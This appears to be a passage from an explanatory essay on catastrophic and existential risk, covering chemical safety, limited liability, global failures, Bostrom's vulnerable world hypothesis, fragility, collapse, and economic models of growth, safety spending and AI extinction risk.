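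The security scholar Paul Stockton (2007), in *Book Review*, compared Perrow's proposals for railways with the government's own plan. Officials suggested secure storage areas, faster journeys and fewer unattended tank cars, but not smaller loads or routes away from cities, which would have cost the industry more and disrupted its operations.

American Scientist objected that spreading people and hazards out only moves the risk elsewhere, which is a fair warning about some of the proposals. If a railway splits a 90-ton load of chlorine into nine shipments, the largest possible leak is a ninth as big, but there are nine chances of a leak. Moving the chlorine by lorry could raise the total risk, because lorries crash more often than trains.

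But the objection does not always hold. Sending chlorine through empty countryside exposes fewer people, even if accidents are just as common. Some users can also replace chlorine gas. After the September 2001 attacks, the main sewage treatment plant in Washington, DC, switched to a liquid bleach that cannot form the same kind of deadly cloud.

Perrow expected industry to block most of his proposals by lobbying, and considered public funding of election campaigns the most important reform. Stockton points out that both houses of Congress voted in 2007 to let states set stricter rules for chemical plants, despite opposition from the industry. He suspects that presenting the change as a matter of national security helped it pass.

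### Why might firms pay too little for safety?

A firm can lose no more than it owns, however much harm it does. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost society $20 billion. A safety system that halves the chance would reduce society's expected loss by $10 million a year, but the company's expected loss by only $500,000. If the system costs $5 million a year, the company would expect to lose money by buying it, even though the benefit to society is twice the cost.

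The gap grows with scale. If the plant expands until an accident would cost $40 billion, the safety system becomes twice as valuable to society, but the company still has only $1 billion to lose. The warehouse owner bought more protection as the warehouse grew because the owner's own goods were at risk. Once a failure can do more damage than the owner could pay for, the owner's incentive to buy protection stops growing.

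Competition makes the problem worse because a firm that keeps spare stock or uses smaller tanks pays for these precautions every year, while a less careful rival may go decades without an accident. Managers may also have left by the time an accident happens.

Governments can require firms to carry insurance, but insurers rarely offer unlimited cover. American law limits the nuclear industry's liability for one accident to about $16 billion, roughly a tenth of what Fukushima cost. Regulators can also make size more expensive. Since the 2008 crisis, they have required the world's largest banks to hold extra capital, with higher requirements for those whose failure would do the most harm.

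## What changes when one failure can reach the whole world?

Spain got its electricity back in April 2025 partly because France and Morocco still had some to send. When an infant formula factory closed in Michigan in 2022, the US government flew in supplies from abroad. In both cases, help came from places the failure had not reached, and a global failure leaves few or no such places.

Without outside help, damage lasts much longer. Suppose the world's factories can build 200 large transformers a year beyond normal demand. If a solar storm destroys 20 in one country, the factories can replace them in about five weeks, and the total lost service is about one transformer-year. If a storm destroys 2,000 around the world, replacing them takes ten years, and the total lost service is about 10,000 transformer-years. Destroying a hundred times as many transformers causes ten thousand times as much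 lost service, even if the factories keep their power.

Local disasters also leave survivors who can learn from them. Airliners have rounded windows because engineers had time to find out why two Comets broke up. Wildavsky's case for trial and error depends on this kind of learning. A global catastrophe may leave no survivors, or leave them struggling too hard to find food to study its cause. People can still learn from near misses and small accidents, but those lessons help only if the large failure resembles them.

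However, a failure can reach most of the world without devastating it. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers in many countries at once, and most customers recovered within days because nearly everything else still worked. Some places may also escape, as American Samoa escaped the 1918 influenza pandemic by keeping ships out. The harm depends on how many places the failure reaches and how much still works in each.

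### One dangerous invention

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

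His main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that building a bomb would be so difficult. Suppose anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could have closed physics departments and banned glass and batteries, but students would have worked out why the departments had closed, and some people would have hidden the materials.

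If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city and had an easy way to do it, there would be 800 such people in a world of eight billion. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". The more destructive a weapon is, the fewer of these people need to be able to make it to cause a catastrophe.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of humanity or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.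 This threshold is well short of extinction, since the Black Death was that bad and humanity recovered.

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not argue that it is true. If it is true, a general defence would require much stronger policing and global government, perhaps including constant surveillance. He treats this as one reason for such powers, to be weighed against their dangers.

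The winding spring argument doesn't cover weapons. But Bostrom also worries about a case closer to that argument, a profitable process with disastrous side effects that are hard to regulate. In either case, the urn only illustrates the danger and gives no way to estimate how many black balls there are.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, replies that some inventions are antidotes to others. Suppose an urn contains one black ball and one white ball that makes the black one harmless. Someone who draws them one at a time has a 50% chance of drawing the black one first, but drawing both together is safe. Tabarrok concludes that more people inventing more things at once can reduce the danger, provided every black ball has an antidote. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could also counter an engineered virus without a surveillance state, which might abuse its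 powers and refuse to give them up.

The weak point is that an antidote can be invented long before it reaches the people who need it. Scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines within weeks of learning the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators first authorised them for general use in late 2020, and many people in poorer countries waited another year or more. People may also need constant protection against a technology that an attacker needs to use only once. Tabarrok answers that an antidote must be cheap enough to keep up with the danger, which is reasonable but assumes much of what he needs to show.

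### Fragility without a dangerous invention

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilisation could destroy itself by drawing only white and grey balls, because each new technology tends to depend on earlier ones. Of the global arguments, this is the closest to the winding spring argument, since every part of the system may be useful and harmless by itself.

Manheim, who studies catastrophic risk, starts with a system that fails if any of its parts fails. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ). With three parts that each fail in 1% of years, the system fails in about 3% of years. With a hundred such parts, it fails in 63% of years. To keep the system's rate at 3%, each of the hundred parts would have to fail about 33 times less often.

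A farm once relied on a family, draught animals and a blacksmith, and if it lost one of these, neighbours could often lend a replacement or help with the work. A modern farm may also need satellite positioning, computer chips, an internet connection and software on distant servers. If the servers stop, a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is in stock, and neighbours who use the same service may be unable to help. A worldwide loss of industrial inputs could eventually cut yields of major crops by a third to a half.

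Manheim's hypothesis goes much further than this. It holds that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He identifies three assumptions, and says the hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

1. In at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, new technology keeps favouring efficiency over resilience.
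2. Economic growth never makes resources so plentiful that people can easily afford to make everything robust.
3. Some weaknesses remain hard to find, so at least some failures surprise everyone.

The third assumption seems safe. The first is doubtful, because engineers often respond to failures by making systems simpler or looser, as Perrow observed. Manheim acknowledges that computer networks can survive the loss of many parts because their designers planned for it, but he argues that they planned for the faults they expected and trimmed the backups to match. Carlson and Doyle's imaginary forest is also vulnerable to events it wasn't designed for.

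The formula also exaggerates the danger if people can find substitutes. A farmer who loses satellite positioning can still steer a tractor, though less precisely. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical, and has since written that the paper did not capture the dynamics correctly. The paper gives good reasons to expect large, unforeseen failures, but much weaker reasons to think collapse is inevitable.

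### Would a collapse be worse than in the past?

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk examines how societies ended over about five thousand years. He calls these societies "Goliaths", meaning large societies in which a few people dominate the rest. Ikenberry's (2026) review of the book lists the common causes of collapse that Kemp found, including overexpansion, inequality, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership.

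Kemp argues that earlier collapses often left ordinary people better off, because they lost a ruler who taxed them and could usually go on farming. Donald's interview with him, *Collapse for the 99%*, reports his view that everyone now lives in one global Goliath. Penguin's description of *Goliath's Curse* (2025) says the next collapse is therefore likely to be "global, swift and irreversible". Few people today could feed themselves without shops, fuel and electricity, and rulers who are losing power may have nuclear weapons.

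Size also seems to have made states less durable. The Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse* quotes Kemp's finding that the average state lasted 326 years and the largest ones only 155. If the chance of collapse were constant over time, these lifespans would imply a chance of about 0.3% a year for the average state and 0.6% for the largest. Large states would then have failed more often and affected more people when they did, which is worse than the "rarer but larger" pattern.

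But a state can end without much harm to its people, so these lifespans are a poor measure of deaths. It is also unclear whether the modern world is a single Goliath. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its people suffered badly, but other countries carried on and could trade with its successors. Kemp is more convincing about how bad a global collapse would be than about how likely it is. He proposes more democratic control as a remedy, and Penguin Random House's *Goliath's Curse* lists among his findings that more democratic societies tended to be more resilient.

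### Could a smaller catastrophe come first?

In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) model what happens as more groups become able to cause a disaster. Suppose 100 groups each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing one. The chance that at least one disaster has happened reaches 10% after about a century and 95% after about 3,000 years. If the number of groups instead doubles every two years, the chance reaches 10% after about ten years and 95% after about twenty. They call the ten years or so between those two points the "dangerous decade".

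They also suggest that the danger might limit itself, because a catastrophe that halted technological progress without killing everyone could happen before people had the means to cause a larger one. They cite an estimate that smaller catastrophes are two to three times as likely as larger ones. If so, a smaller one would come first between two-thirds and three-quarters of the time. This limit would fail if dangerous technology spread so fast that many smaller catastrophes happened together and added up to a global one.

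This protection is little comfort, since it is itself a catastrophe. Past disasters also haven't reliably halted technology. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity and sped up the development of the atomic bomb. Von Neumann was struck by how quickly industrial life recovered even in the places that recent wars had hit hardest.

The model also leaves out defences. Shovelain and Turchin use computer viruses as an example of explosive growth, from about one new virus a year to a million pieces of malware a day. But computers remained useful because security also improved.

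### Is it safer to move faster?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk* (2013) that faster economic and technological development is welcome because it shortens the wait between a danger and its remedy. It might let someone design a deadly virus sooner, but it also brings forward the means to stop one. He thought this mattered especially because many of the worst dangers are probably ones that nobody has imagined and so can't prepare for specifically.

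Suppose a danger will appear in year 20 and its remedy in year 60, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 82%. If everything happens twice as fast, the danger appears in year 10 and the remedy in year 30, and the chance rises to 90%. But if the remedy needs a treaty that will still take until year 60, the danger lasts 50 years and the chance falls to 78%. Faster progress therefore lowers the risk only if the remedy speeds up too.

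Karnofsky accepted that particular technologies could raise the risk. He also thought slower development could be safer if people had identified a danger in advance and had a promising plan that needed time, but in 2013 he knew of no compelling example of such a case.

#### The model

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner turned this reasoning into a mathematical model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024, revised 2025). They consider only existential catastrophes, which humanity could never recover from.

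The chance of survival is e⁻ˣ, where x is the hazard rate summed over time. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year for 100 years, x is 0.1 and the chance of survival is 90.5%. If the dangerous period lasts 50 years, x is 0.05 and the chance is 95.1%.

A hazard that depends only on the technology people have reached is called a state risk. Nuclear weapons are an example, because they remain dangerous for as long as they exist. If the hazard is of this kind, faster progress lowers X because people spend less time at each level of technology. Faster progress can lower X even if the hazard rises at first, because people would have reached the more dangerous levels anyway.

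But the danger may come from making an advance rather than living with it (transition risk), as when a laboratory runs a risky experiment for the first time. If each of 100 advances carries a one-off risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving them all is 90.5% whether they take 100 years or 50. Faster progress could increase the risk if advances are more dangerous when people make several at once. The table shows how doubling the speed of progress changes the risk, starting from 0.1% a year for 100 years.

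| How the yearly hazard responds to doubling the speed | X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same (state risk) | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| Doubles (a fixed risk per advance) | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| Quadruples (simultaneous advances add to the danger) | 0.2 | 81.9% |

The 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, took this to mean that people can outrun risk. But it also quotes the paper's caveat that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard increases more than proportionally with the rate of experiments.

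#### Does the hazard ever fall?

Technology that grows at a steady 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, however advanced it already is. If the hazard rate never falls below 0.1% a year, each doubling adds at least 0.035 to X, the cumulative hazard, so X grows without limit. The chance of survival is at most 37% after 1,000 years and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 years. With this minimum hazard rate, catastrophe is eventually certain, and faster growth cannot prevent it.

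Stopping technological progress would not prevent an eventual catastrophe unless the hazard at that level of technology were zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

As with any repeated risk of ruin, humanity can last indefinitely only if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough. If the hazard is 0.1% a year in the first century and halves every century, the chance of survival stays above 81%. If it instead falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its first level in successive centuries, the hazard summed over all centuries grows without limit, though very slowly, and the chance of survival falls towards zero.

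In the long run, the winding spring argument depends on whether the hazard eventually declines. If larger failures always outgrow protection, catastrophe is certain however slowly technology advances. If protection eventually overtakes them, the rise in risk is temporary, and the argument may hold for this century but not for the next thousand years.

Even if catastrophe is certain in the end, it can take far longer to arrive at one level of risk than at another. Suppose people could either stop at a level of technology with a hazard of 0.01% a year, or cross a period of 50 years at 1% a year and then be safe. Crossing gives them a 61% chance of survival, while stopping gives them a better chance for about the first 5,000 years and a worse one after that. A commenter in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly objects that hurrying may be a mistake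 if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. How much this matters depends on how much people value the distant future.

### Can wealth bring the hazard down?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main reason to expect risk to decline is that people devote a larger share of their resources to safety as they get richer. In their model, better technology raises the hazard, but people can lower it by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for disease monitoring. In their main simulation, doubling technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can, but halves it if they keep their old level of consumption and spend the gain on safety.

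It makes sense for poor people to choose consumption over safety at first. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they choose more safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a shape economists call a Kuznets curve. For the hazard to fall fast enough in the model, each doubling of consumption must be worth less than the one before.

The simulation starts in 1949. The hazard has risen to about 0.1% a year by today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of survival from now on is about 65%. Skipping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, while halving the hazard at every date would, by the same formula, raise it by about 16 points. So even if faster growth is safer, direct work on safety could matter far more.

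These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and they imply huge sacrifices. In the long run, the share of possible consumption that people actually consume halves about every 58 years, though their consumption still grows. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the true effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and any spending that also serves other purposes.

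They also warn that the result depends on good policy. If safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while technology accelerates, the chance of survival can fall to zero. They consider speeding up all technology together, but speeding up vaccines while discouraging research that makes diseases deadlier would probably be better.

#### The criticisms

Two well-known criticisms address earlier drafts that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. He first proposed the curve in 2019 in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Even then, he accepted that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and research brought rapidly diminishing returns.

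Shulman thinks growth makes protection from ordinary disasters better value, but he was sceptical of the 2019 draft. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the online discussion of that draft, he argued that even rich countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest by rivals. This criticism applies equally to the 2024 model, in which a single planner chooses how much safety to buy, whereas two rich countries may both want to disarm but be afraid to go first.

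According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version of the model tied risk to consumption, when the growth of technology probably drives the most worrying risks. If so, consuming less may not make anyone safer. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, an analysis of the earlier model, partly defends it on the grounds that knowing how to build a weapon does no damage until someone builds it. This defence is weaker for research that is itself dangerous, such as work on live viruses.

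The 2024 model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers Thorstad. It answers the objection about what causes the risk, but the model still assumes that giving up enough consumption can always reduce the hazard, and nobody has shown this is true of every dangerous technology.

### When each advance is a gamble

The Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled transition risk in 2016. In his "Russian roulette" model, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, each new technology has a small chance of killing everyone. The speed of progress does not change the total risk, but stopping reduces it. If extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer, they eventually prefer to stop rather than risk another technology.

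Jones later applied this reasoning to AI, which might bring very fast growth or human extinction. The newsletter article *AI acceleration*, from *Faster, please!*, summarises his conclusion that even infinite wealth might not justify the risk, though longer lives might.

Suppose people rate a year of life at today's income as worth 4, doubling their income adds 0.5, and each further doubling adds half as much as the last. Even infinite wealth would then raise the value of a year only to 5, so they would accept at most a 20% chance of death to get it. But if AI doubled their lifespans, they would accept up to a 50% chance of death, even with no extra income. Anyone who also cared about future generations would accept much less risk.

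The same reasoning supports heavy spending on safety, the subject of Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* At a typical American value of about $10 million per life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. But Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn that such spending may come too late if an AI's values become fixed first. In some of their cases, people would prefer not to build the technology.

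Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a single AI company that faces both kinds of risk. AI systems already in use create a hazard every month, and training a stronger one adds a separate hazard. Slowing down alone therefore adds months of the first hazard and leaves the second unchanged.

A pause can still help if the company spends it on safety research, because what it learns protects every later model. Karnofsky allowed for this exception, in which people know the danger in advance and have a plan that needs time. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. That chance can fall to 8% if the company does only safety research at first, then develops its models at the original pace while continuing that research. Customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

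These figures are based on forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan's regulator wants to cap the monthly risk and also limit the delay to 12 months, so that a rival does not catch up. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can do both.
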